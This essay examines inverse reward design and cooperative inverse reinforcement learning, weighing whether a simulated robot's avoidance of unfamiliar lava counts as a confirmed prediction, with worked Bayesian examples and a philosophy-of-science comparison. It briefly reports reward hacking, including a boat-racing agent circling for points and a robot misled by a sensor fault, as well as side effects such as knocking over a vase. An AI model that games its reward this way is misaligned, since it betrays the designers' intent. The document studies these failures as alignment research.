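# Inverse reward design and the avoidance of unfamiliar states: a test of the assistance-game framework

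## Misspecified rewards and the assistance-game framework

Inverse reward design is a method for making a robot behave sensibly when its designer has given it a flawed objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan introduced it in 2017 in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers often tell a robot what to do by writing a reward function, which gives a number to each state or path, and the robot tries to maximize the total. In inverse reward design, the robot treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

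Their running example concerns a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a pot of gold. She writes a reward function meant to keep the robot on the dirt unless a shortcut over the grass would save a lot of time. It works well on the terrain she had in mind. But Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and when the robot comes to a place with lava, it drives in. When Hadfield-Menell retold the story in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, the designers had sent their robot to all fifty American states and forgotten about Hawaii.

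Simulated robots that used inverse reward design and a cautious way of planning tended to go around the lava, although nobody had told them it was bad. Four of the five authors had published a general theory of such situations, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the year before. Counting the lava result as a success for CIRL requires showing that the avoidance follows from the theory, which takes some work. It takes more work to show that the avoidance was new and that anyone outside the original group has confirmed it.

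### States, features and rewards

Planning research describes a robot's world as a set of states. In Alice's case, a state is the map square on which the robot stands. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as moving one square north, and a transition rule determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state when the outcome is uncertain. The states, actions, transition rule and a reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Planning means computing the policy, or the path, with the highest total reward.

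Inverse reward design, like much of the work before it, builds the reward function from features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the square is grass. The reward of a state s is the weighted sum w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of s and w lists their weights.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose Alice gives the target a weight of 10, each dirt square −1 and each grass square −3. A path over eight dirt squares to the target totals 2. A shortcut over three dirt squares and one grass square totals 4, so the robot takes the shortcut, as Alice would wish. Now suppose there is lava between the robot and the target. Alice's function has no entry for lava, which amounts to a weight of 0, so it penalizes dirt but not lava. A path over two dirt squares and three lava squares totals 8.

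The proxy reward is the function Alice wrote down. The true reward is the function that would express what she wants in every situation, and it might assign −100 to lava. In the training environment (the setting she had in mind or tested in), the two functions assign the same reward to every path because there is no lava.

Proxy rewards fail in two broad ways, both set out as research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One is the side effect, which is harm done because the proxy left something out. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and going around it takes longer, the robot will probably knock it over. Alice could add a penalty for knocking over vases, but she would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets and the walls, and she is unlikely to think of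 everything.

Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designer did not want. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to win but rewarded the game's score, which was easy to measure. The boat ended up going in circles, the wrong way round the track, collecting an item that raised the score. Hadfield-Menell expects such failures to be more serious in more capable systems, because a better optimizer finds more of the ways the written reward differs from the intended one.

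### Learning a reward from behavior

One alternative to writing reward functions by hand is to have the robot infer the reward from what people do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines this problem as finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behavior, which is the reverse of planning. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* illustrates it with a self-driving car. An algorithm uses recordings of human driving to estimate the weights that drivers put on various features, and the car then plans with those weights.

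Behavior rarely singles out one reward function. For example, a driver who never meets a cyclist drives the same way however much weight she gives to cyclists' safety. Early algorithms chose one candidate reward function by a rule of thumb. Later Bayesian versions instead gave each candidate a probability, on the assumption that people mostly choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found two faults with inverse reinforcement learning as a way of getting robots to serve people. One, which is easy to fix, is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. If it watches someone get her coffee every morning, it will try to get coffee for itself. She needs a robot that has the coffee ready while she is still washing her face, as Hadfield-Menell put it on AXRP.

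The other, deeper fault of inverse reinforcement learning is that it assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching. Someone making coffee who knows that a robot is learning from her will explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee. This teaches the robot more than making the coffee as quickly as possible would, but the standard setup cannot represent the difference.

### A game with one shared reward

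Their remedy was a game with two players, a human and a robot, who share a reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the value of θ. At every step, both players observe the state and each picks an action. Both then receive the reward R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a the human's action and b the robot's. Each sees the other's action, and the world moves to a new state. The robot receives the human's actual reward, so it has no separate objective.

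The robot updates its belief, the probability it gives to each possible value of θ, as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies requires the robot to track only the current state and this belief. They also showed that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Solving that problem is still hard, but it takes exponentially less computation than solving a general cooperative game in which the players hold private information.

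A toy example in the paper shows how the game changes the human's best action. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

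The paper's experiments support this. A simulated human moved around a grid while the robot observed, and then the robot took over from a random square. On one map, a human who maximized her own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who chose her route to inform the robot visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn values of θ, the robot had less regret after observing the informative routes, meaning that it lost less true reward by acting on what it had inferred.

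The 2016 paper lists "active teaching, active learning, and communicative actions" as results of optimal play in its game. All three concern how a human and a robot pass information to each other. The list does not include avoiding unfamiliar states or side effects. The experiments could hardly have shown either, because the robot took over on the same map, with the same features, on which the human had just taught it. Theories can have consequences that their authors miss, so the omission leaves open whether avoidance follows from the framework, but the paper does not predict it.

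In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together. He and his co-authors had chosen the simplest assumptions they could, with preferences that never change and a world that both players see in full, and he said that this does not accurately model the real world. On AXRP, he called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. Such a definition yields predictions only once somebody specifies what kind of action the human takes and how the robot learns from it.

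### From the 2016 framework to the 2017 result

Researchers now mostly use the name "assistance games" for problems in which a human and a robot share the human's reward but only the human knows it. Hadfield-Menell treats CIRL as the simplest assistance game, while others use the two names interchangeably. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, treats them as the same and gives methods for the two players to learn good strategies over repeated rounds. Researchers are still developing the framework, and much of their work aims to make it computable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for cases where a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty.

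The CIRL paper appeared in June 2016 and was presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS that December. Also in June 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it among possible approaches to side effects, while warning that practical systems were a long way off. They listed separately the idea of making an agent uncertain about its reward function, with a starting assumption that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. *Inverse Reward Design* followed in November 2017 and was presented at NIPS the next month. Of its five authors, only Milli had not worked on the CIRL paper. The 2016 framework therefore came early enough that it could have predicted the avoidance of unfamiliar states, but so did at least one other idea that may deserve some of the credit.

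On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as an assistance game with two turns. First, the human looks at a training environment and picks a proxy reward. The robot then goes to a new environment, which the human does not know in advance, and tries to maximize her true reward there. The human's only move is to write down a reward function, and the robot has to infer θ from it. In his thesis, he also counts procedures for designing rewards as "a useful class of assistance games", but he put inverse reward design in a chapter on uncertainty about goals and introduced CIRL only in the next chapter.

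Both descriptions come from the result's first author and date from 2021, nearly four years after the result. They are good evidence that inverse reward design can take the form of an assistance game, but weaker evidence that anyone arrived at the lava result by reasoning from the 2016 framework.

*Inverse Reward Design* made modest claims when it was published. According to the conference abstract, it "takes a step towards alleviating negative side effects and preventing reward hacking". The abstract gives a more everyday example than lava, a car that drives too fast on snowy roads because its designer was thinking of clean ones. It does not mention CIRL or describe the results as confirming a prediction. The broadest claim, which concerns what the method can do, appears in the caption to the main results, and Hadfield-Menell kept it in his thesis: "we are able to create generic incentives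 to avoid unseen or novel states".

The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's NIPS, described the inverse reward design results as encouraging for toy environments but left open how well they would carry over to more complex ones. It also raised the concern that a robot of this kind might avoid anything new, "whether it be lava or gold".

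## What a theory must do to earn credit for a prediction

A robot that goes around lava is weak evidence for the assistance-game framework if somebody designed the framework to produce that behavior, or if any cautious robot would have done the same. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether a theory earns more credit for predicting a fact than for being built to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought it strange that any scientist would be impressed by such a prediction.

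### Lakatos on progress

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must make risky predictions, ones that could turn out false. Imre Lakatos revised this in a 1970 essay by judging series of related theories, which he called research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as those about starting conditions or instruments, which supporters change when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another planet.

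Anyone can rescue a theory this way, so Lakatos required each new version to have excess content, meaning that it predicts some new fact that the previous version did not. A series of versions that meets this condition is theoretically progressive. It is also empirically progressive if some of the new predictions turn out to be true. Logic alone can settle whether a version has excess content, but finding out whether its extra predictions are true may take many years, and Lakatos asked only for an occasional success. He was stricter about what counts as a new fact, which has to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Going from one white swan to "all swans are white" is not progress, because it predicts only more white swans.

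Lakatos also expected the early versions of a good programme to be false. Newton's first model had a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed point-like sun, which his own third law rules out. He then worked through a planned series of better models. CIRL, as the simplest assistance game, resembles that first model.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of assistance games would be the claim that the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. The protective belt would hold the assumptions about what the human can do, what mistakes she makes and how the robot plans. Inverse reward design changes the belt, because the human now writes a reward function instead of acting in front of the robot. This change is theoretically progressive if it yields a prediction that the 2016 version lacked. The obvious candidate is the prediction that the robot will avoid unfamiliar terrain.

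### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Astronomers could attribute more than 500 seconds of arc per century of this motion to the pull of the other planets (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). About 45 seconds, give or take 5, remained unexplained, and this had been a known problem for more than half a century when Albert Einstein took it up. In November 1915, he showed that general relativity adds 43 seconds (Janssen and Renn, 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*).

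This was his second attempt. In June 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso had done the calculation with a draft of the theory. They first got 1,821 seconds, because their value for the Sun's mass was ten times too large and the formula squares it. Correcting the mass gave 18. They looked for other effects that might supply the rest, but the effect of the Sun's rotation was much too small and went in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the draft theory for two more years.

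By Popper's rules, Einstein should have given up his 1913 theory of gravitation when it explained less than half of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Janssen and Renn consider his decision to keep it perfectly rational, since the result was disappointing but hardly fatal. Lakatos offers another defense. He argues that no result refutes a theory until a better one is available, so a test always involves at least two theories and the data. In 1913, there was no better theory of Mercury's orbit. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, points out that the main rival, Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravitation, could not account for the orbit either.

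Both versions of Einstein's theory give an advance per orbit of kπA/(a(1 − e²)), where A depends on the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. In the draft theory k is 1.25, and in the final theory it is 3, so the predicted advance rises by a factor of 2.4, from 18 to about 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers already had values for A, a and e, so Einstein had nothing left to adjust.

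### New in what sense?

Popper and, most of the time, Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Mercury's orbit fails this test because astronomers had already measured the anomaly that Einstein's theory explained. The bending of starlight passes, since the theory implied that light grazing the Sun bends by about 1.7 seconds of arc, and nobody had measured this until the eclipse expeditions of 1919.

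Most physicists would nevertheless give Einstein credit for Mercury. Elie Zahar tried to explain why in 1973. He proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. He thought Mercury qualified, but Weinstein cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein already hoped his theory would explain the orbit.

Mercury's orbit comes closer to meeting a related standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls use-novelty: the theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact. Einstein did not tune his equations to yield 43, but he listed the draft theory's figure of 18 among his reasons for abandoning it. The known gap therefore helped him reject one set of equations, although it did not supply the next. John Worrall, who developed this account with Zahar, later asked whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, regardless of whether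 he used it. The orbit seems to meet this test, because Einstein reached the final equations by requiring that they keep the same form in all coordinate systems, and that requirement does not depend on Mercury.

Alan Musgrave objected that Zahar's approach makes credit depend on biography, so two scientists could publish the same theory and deserve different amounts of credit for the same fact. *On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988) uses the history of chemistry to show that the biography is often hard to establish. Historians have variously traced Lavoisier's theory of combustion to the disappearance of heated diamonds, to effervescence, to the nature of acids, or to the weight that metals gain when heated. Each account leaves a different set of facts that can support the theory.

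Musgrave preferred to call a fact novel if the best rival theory gives no reason to expect it. Mercury's orbit counts strongly as novel when the rival is Newton's or Nordström's theory. But Paul Gerber and Emil Wiechert had each explained the orbit without general relativity. Einstein dismissed both explanations, but anyone who took them seriously would have to count the orbit as less novel. Worrall objected that when a surprising fact turns up, the supporters of any theory can simply add it to their theory, and Musgrave's test gives the credit to whoever does so first. To fix this, Carrier requires the same hypothesis to explain at least one further, independent fact that the rival cannot. General relativity meets this requirement because it explains both Mercury's orbit and the bending of light.

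### Whether novelty matters at all

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that when somebody proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, there is usually some other reason to believe it. That reason and the data together support the hypothesis, and the order of events adds nothing. Colin Howson gave a simple case in which fitting a hypothesis to the data is plainly fine. If we draw many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 60% of the draws are black, the data strongly support the hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though we took that hypothesis directly from the data.

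On this view, only the logical relation between the theory, the evidence and whatever else we know counts. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, looks for an objective theory of confirmation along these lines. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) is the best reply I know of in this literature, and it does not make the overly strong claim that fitting known data is always bad.

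They point out that real data contain errors, and that a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit the errors along with the pattern. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory predict new data badly. They estimate how well a model will predict with a score from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it increases that logarithm by more than one.

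Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before forming hers. Who predicted what matters only if we can't score both theories directly. In that case, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. Readers of a machine-learning paper are between these two cases, because they can inspect the published method and count its settings but rarely know how many others the researchers tried first.

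Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that fitting known data is sometimes better than predicting new data. One argument is that people are less likely to have manipulated data that existed before the theory. This matters in simulation research, where the same team often invents the method, builds the test world and reports the score.

Deborah Mayo focuses on the severity of the test rather than its timing. For her, a test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. A teacher who averages her students' exam scores and concludes that the result is the class mean has built her hypothesis from the data, but it has still passed a very severe test, because it could hardly have fitted the scores if it were false. By contrast, a study that checks dozens of child-rearing practices against dozens of later traits and reports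 the strongest correlations is a weak test, because some correlations would turn up by chance even if no practice had any effect. For a simulated robot, the equivalent question is how often a method that did not work would still have kept the robot out of the lava on the maps the method's inventors chose.

### Which premise gets the credit

A theory almost never yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions, and a successful prediction might be due mostly to them. Lakatos recognized an extreme form of this problem, the "tacking paradox", in which someone could attach an unrelated but true prediction to any theory and count the result as progress. He admitted that ruling this out requires connecting the parts by more than the word "and".

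Worrall uses a less artificial case, the wave theory of light, to show how to divide the credit. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of each color. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark bands, and physicists can calculate the wavelength from their spacing. The bands then support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. Worrall's general point is that data used this way give no further support to the general theory. The general theory does gain support when a different experiment agrees with the calculated wavelength.

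Some facts follow almost directly from a theory's core. The planets sometimes seem to move backward across the sky. If the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun, an observer on Earth should see this whenever the Earth overtakes another planet or is overtaken by one. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center had to add extra circles to the planets' paths to get the same effect.

The lava result also depended on several premises, including a shared reward, a model of how designers write reward functions, and cautious planning. Removing or replacing one premise at a time can help show which of them deserve credit. If the robot still avoids lava when ordinary statistical inference replaces the two-player game, the avoidance is little evidence for the game.

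### Three meanings of "independently corroborated"

A result may be called independent because the theory was constructed without it, because other people obtained it, or because predicting it required no assumptions from outside the theory. A result can easily be independent in one of these senses and not the others.

The Mercury case is mixed on the first, as the fate of the draft theory shows, but strong on the second. The astronomers who measured the gap had no stake in relativity, and other physicists checked the mathematics. Willem de Sitter also got 18 seconds from the draft equations, and Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution of the final equations about a month after Einstein published an approximate one. On the third, Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived the motion without any special hypotheses.

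Carrier uses the barometer to explain the limits of having other people repeat a test. Evangelista Torricelli's idea that air has weight explained why suction pumps fail above about ten meters. It also implied that mercury would rise less high than water, in proportion to its density, and that the column would be shorter on a mountain. Carrier counts these as three facts. Taking a barometer up a second mountain makes the third fact more certain but does not add a fourth. Running the 2017 code again would likewise make its result more certain without adding a new fact.

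### What a design framework can predict

An assistance game describes a robot that somebody would have to build and a human who plays by the rules of the game, unlike general relativity, which describes planets that already exist. Hadfield-Menell, who regards such games mainly as an analytical tool, explained on AXRP that the user specifies a strategy for the human, a strategy for the robot, and assumptions about the environment and possible goals, then works out how well the pair would do. He thought that this could reveal which designs are likely to fail, but that it does not provide a recipe for building good ones.

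A tool like this can still make predictions, but they come in different kinds, and it's easy to take evidence for one kind as evidence for another.

Some predictions are mathematical consequences of a theory's premises, such as the claim that a robot's best strategy is to avoid certain states. We can prove such a claim or refute it with a counterexample. Simulations can illustrate it or expose a mistake in the proof or the code, but successful runs add little to a correct proof.

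Other predictions are that a method works, for instance that a robot with limited computing power, using approximations, causes less harm than one that follows its written reward literally. Testing such a prediction requires comparing the method with good alternatives, preferably in environments that its inventors did not choose. The tests should also measure the method's drawbacks, such as how often the robot refuses to cross harmless ground.

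Inverse reward design also assumes that human designers write reward functions that work well in the setting they have in mind. To test that, researchers would have to give people a setting, ask them to write reward functions, and see whether their choices and mistakes match the model. A simulated designer cannot provide this evidence if its programmers made it choose exactly as the robot's model assumes. Hadfield-Menell stressed on AXRP that engineers cannot pick the human's strategy, because biology, training and upbringing limit it.

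### The checks, in order

1. State the consequence, including its conditions. "The robot avoids lava" is too loose. The claim should specify what the robot has seen, what it believes about the reward, how it plans, and what it does as a result. The usual mistake is to leave the claim so vague that any cautious behavior counts as a success.

2. Derive it. Write down every premise and find out which ones the conclusion needs. People tend to credit the famous framework with work that an auxiliary assumption did.

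3. Date it. Find out when the theory, the derivation and the result each appeared, and what the authors already knew or were trying to achieve. It is a mistake to read a later description of the theory back into the original, or to assume that a result published second played no part in the design.

4. Grade the test by asking how likely a false claim would have been to pass. The common error here is to treat a simulation that has the theory's assumptions built in as evidence that the assumptions are true.

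5. Look for repetition, by other people and under different conditions. Citations are not repetitions, and neither are new papers that describe the old experiment.

6. Look for rivals that predict the same thing. Researchers often compare a new method only with a robot that obeys its written reward to the letter, and almost any form of caution would beat that robot on a map with lava.

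## Inferring the intended goal from the reward a designer wrote

Any prediction about lava depends on what the robot believes after it receives Alice's reward function. To work this out, inverse reward design starts with a model of how designers choose reward functions. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals that might have led Alice to choose hers.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

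Singh, Lewis and Barto had already studied the designer's side of this problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They asked which reward function would be best to build into a given agent. A fitness function scores the agent's behavior over its whole lifetime, and the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face.

The reward function a designer gives an agent can differ a lot from the one that expresses her own goal. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained fitness on every step when it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to its fitness directly, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best function based on fitness alone penalized thirst. In *Reward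 Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from her own.

*Inverse Reward Design* keeps this problem but assumes that the designer is the one with limited abilities, so the proxy reward differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes. Its reward design problem has four parts:

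- the true reward
- the training environment
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the path the robot will take under each proxy, or the probability of each path

The designer expects the robot to work in the training environment, and she tries to choose a proxy reward that makes it earn a high true reward there. *RDA* (2026) extends this formulation to designers who describe the behavior they want in text or video.

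In the inverse problem, the robot knows the training environment, the proxies Alice could have written, the agent model and the proxy she actually wrote. It doesn't know the true reward, so it uses this information to infer how probable each candidate is.

### From an assumption about designers to a posterior

The method rests on what the paper calls Assumption 1: a designer is likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it produces truly good behavior in the training environment. As a formula, the probability that she writes the proxy p is

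P(p | w, M) = exp(β w · φ_p) / Z(w)

where

- w is a candidate for the weights of the true reward, p is the list of weights in the proxy, and M is the training environment.
- φ_p lists the features of the path that the robot takes in M when it maximizes p, such as six dirt cells, no grass and no lava. If the robot sometimes takes other paths, φ_p is the average.
- w · φ_p is the reward that this behavior earns if w is the true reward.
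- β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses one of the best.
- Z(w), the normalizing term, is the sum of exp(β w · φ_q) over every proxy q that she could have written. It makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, where P(w) is the prior, the probability that the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

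P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ_p) / Z(w)

Alice's weights enter this formula only through φ_p, the behavior they produce on the training map. The robot therefore treats her reward function only as evidence of which behavior was good on that map.

The inference works mainly because the proxy depends on M. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead treats the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. Under that assumption, a robot cannot distinguish the weights that Alice had reason to get right from those that never mattered on her map.

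### A worked example

Suppose each dirt cell is worth −1, each grass cell −1 or −3, and each lava cell −10, 0 or +7. The robot starts by giving each of the six possible reward functions a probability of 1/6. Alice picks her proxy from the same six. The training map has two routes to the target, one over six dirt cells and the other over two dirt cells and two grass cells. The target adds the same amount to both routes, so we can leave it out. Alice's proxy sets grass at −3 and lava at 0, and the robot, which plans perfectly, takes the dirt route. Let β = 1.

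| If grass is really worth | Dirt route earns | Grass route earns | Probability of Alice's proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −8 | 0.294 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.040 | 0.12 |

Three of the six proxies send the robot over dirt and three send it over grass. If grass is worth −3, then Z(w) = 3(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), and the probability that Alice writes this proxy is e⁻⁶ / Z(w), or 0.294. If grass is worth −1, then Z(w) = 3(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), and the probability falls to 0.040. The two values of grass were equally likely at first, so dividing each of these probabilities by their sum gives a probability of 0.88 that grass is worth −3 and 0.12 that it is worth −1.

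The dirt route earns −6 in both rows, so without Z(w) the robot could learn nothing about grass from Alice's choice. With Z(w), the robot also considers the proxies she could have written instead. If each grass cell had a reward of −1, she could have written a proxy that earned −4, so the fact that she didn't is evidence against that reward.

Lava is different because neither route crosses any. The number of lava cells is zero in φ_p and in every term of Z(w), so the value of lava doesn't affect the formula, and its three possible values each keep a probability of one third. A robot that took Alice's function literally would assign a probability of 1 to lava being worth 0, but this one still assigns a probability of one third to −10.

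The prior already contained that doubt. The inference provided no evidence that lava is dangerous, and it left +7 and −10 equally probable. Deciding how the robot should act given such a wide range is a planning problem.

One drawback is that the posterior would be the same if Alice had written −10 for lava. Someone who penalizes lava before testing the robot near any presumably wants the robot to avoid it. The model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that she chose her weights only for their effects on the training map.

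Adding lava to the training map would not necessarily help either. If both routes crossed one lava cell, the lava's value would change both totals equally and cancel out. *Inverse Reward Design* proves more generally that adding the same quantities to the features of every path leaves the posterior unchanged. The robot can learn about a feature only if some available paths have more of it than others.

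The reward a designer chooses may not show how much she cares about a particular feature. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights for stops and price until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight. She never sets a weight for overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one. Later it buys a cheaper overnight flight that she doesn't want. Mindermann and colleagues note that a person who knew only that she dislikes stops would also struggle to say which flight she would prefer.

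A second training map can settle what lava is worth. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods. Suppose Alice again chooses from the six functions, this time for a map where the robot can take either three dirt cells or one dirt cell and one lava cell, and the robot takes the three dirt cells. The probability that lava is worth −10 then rises from one third to 0.94, while the probability of 0 drops to 0.06 and the probability of +7 falls almost to zero.

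The posterior of 0.88 for grass = −3 depends on β and on the agent model. It would be 0.98 with β = 2 and 0.5 with β = 0. The 2017 paper also assumes a less reliable planner that takes each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's proxy reward. On Alice's first map, such a robot would take the dirt route 88% of the time, and the posterior would fall to 0.82. None of these changes affects the probabilities for lava.

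### Approximating the normalizing term

With six proxies, Z(w) takes a few seconds to work out by hand. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there would be ten billion proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find the path it leads to. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies. Statisticians call a problem with these two layers of difficulty doubly intractable. The robot can't skip Z(w), because it differs from one candidate w to the next, and in the example that difference was the only source of information about grass.

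One approximation is to draw a random sample of N proxies and add up only those. *Inverse Reward Design* also includes the candidate w itself in the sum, as though Alice could have written the true reward:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β w · φ_i)

Here φ_i lists the features of the path that the i-th sampled proxy leads to, and φ_w does the same for w. The robot needs to plan only once for each sampled proxy and once for each candidate, because it can reuse the sampled proxies' paths for every candidate. Including w helped in experiments. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell suggests that this is because the largest term often dominates a sum of exponentials, and no path earns more under w than the one w leads to.

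The 2017 paper gives the first term as w · φ_w, without the exponential. This must be a typo, because it would make the normalizing term about −6 on Alice's first map, and the probabilities would be negative. The exponential appears in the thesis and in the definition of Z(w) that the formula is meant to approximate.

The other approximation adds up paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

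where the sum runs over every path ξ that the robot could take in the training environment. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy. It then pretends that she has shown it this behavior β times, and infers her reward from these imaginary demonstrations. The better it thinks she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

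On Alice's first map, this method gives exactly the same answer as the full calculation, although the two can differ on larger maps. *Inverse Reward Design* says the approximation is unsurprising, because the proxy only indicates which behavior is good in the training environment. This helps identify which premise explains the result. If a robot can get nearly the same posterior by watching demonstrations, its doubt about lava does not depend on anything peculiar to written reward functions.

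### Two sensors that stop agreeing

The same inference applies to a simple form of reward hacking. Suppose the robot has two sensors, each of which labels every cell as dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agree on the training map, and Alice's proxy uses only the first. Later the robot encounters lava, which the first sensor labels as target and the second as grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally will head for the lava just as it would for the real target.

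Suppose each candidate reward has a separate set of weights for each sensor. Where the sensors agree, the reward for a grass cell is the sum of the two sensors' weights for grass. The training map can therefore provide evidence about this sum but not about how it divides between the sensors. The same is true of dirt and the target.

Suppose the sums are 10 for the target and −3 for grass. If all the weight belongs to the first sensor, as in Alice's proxy, the lava cell is worth 10. If it all belongs to the second, the cell is worth −3. An even split gives 5 − 1.5, or 3.5. All three candidates give the same reward on every training path, so if they started out equally probable, they remain so. All three also give the real target, which both sensors label correctly, a value of 10. The robot is therefore sure of the real target's value but not of the lava's.

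In the earlier example, lava's weight made no difference because the training routes had no lava. Here the problem is that both sensors respond together on every training cell. In both cases, two candidates remain tied whenever the difference between their rewards is the same on every training path.

As before, the robot can consider only the alternatives its prior includes. If its prior ruled out any role for the second sensor, it would conclude from the same map that the strange cell is worth 10.

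### The parallel with language

*Inverse Reward Design* compares its method to pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. If someone says that Alex ate some of the cookies, most listeners conclude that he didn't eat them all. The sentence would still be literally true if he had eaten them all, but the speaker would probably have said "all".

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, gives a numerical example. A listener who hears that Alex ate "some" of four cookies, and takes the word literally, gives a probability of 0.25 to each number from one to four. If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four, saying "all" would lead this listener to the right answer for certain, while saying "some" would do so only a quarter of the time. Degen's model speaker therefore says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. A listener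 who knows this and hears "some" should lower the probability that Alex ate all four from 0.25 to about 0.06 because, as with Alice's grass, the speaker passed up an option that would have fit that case better.

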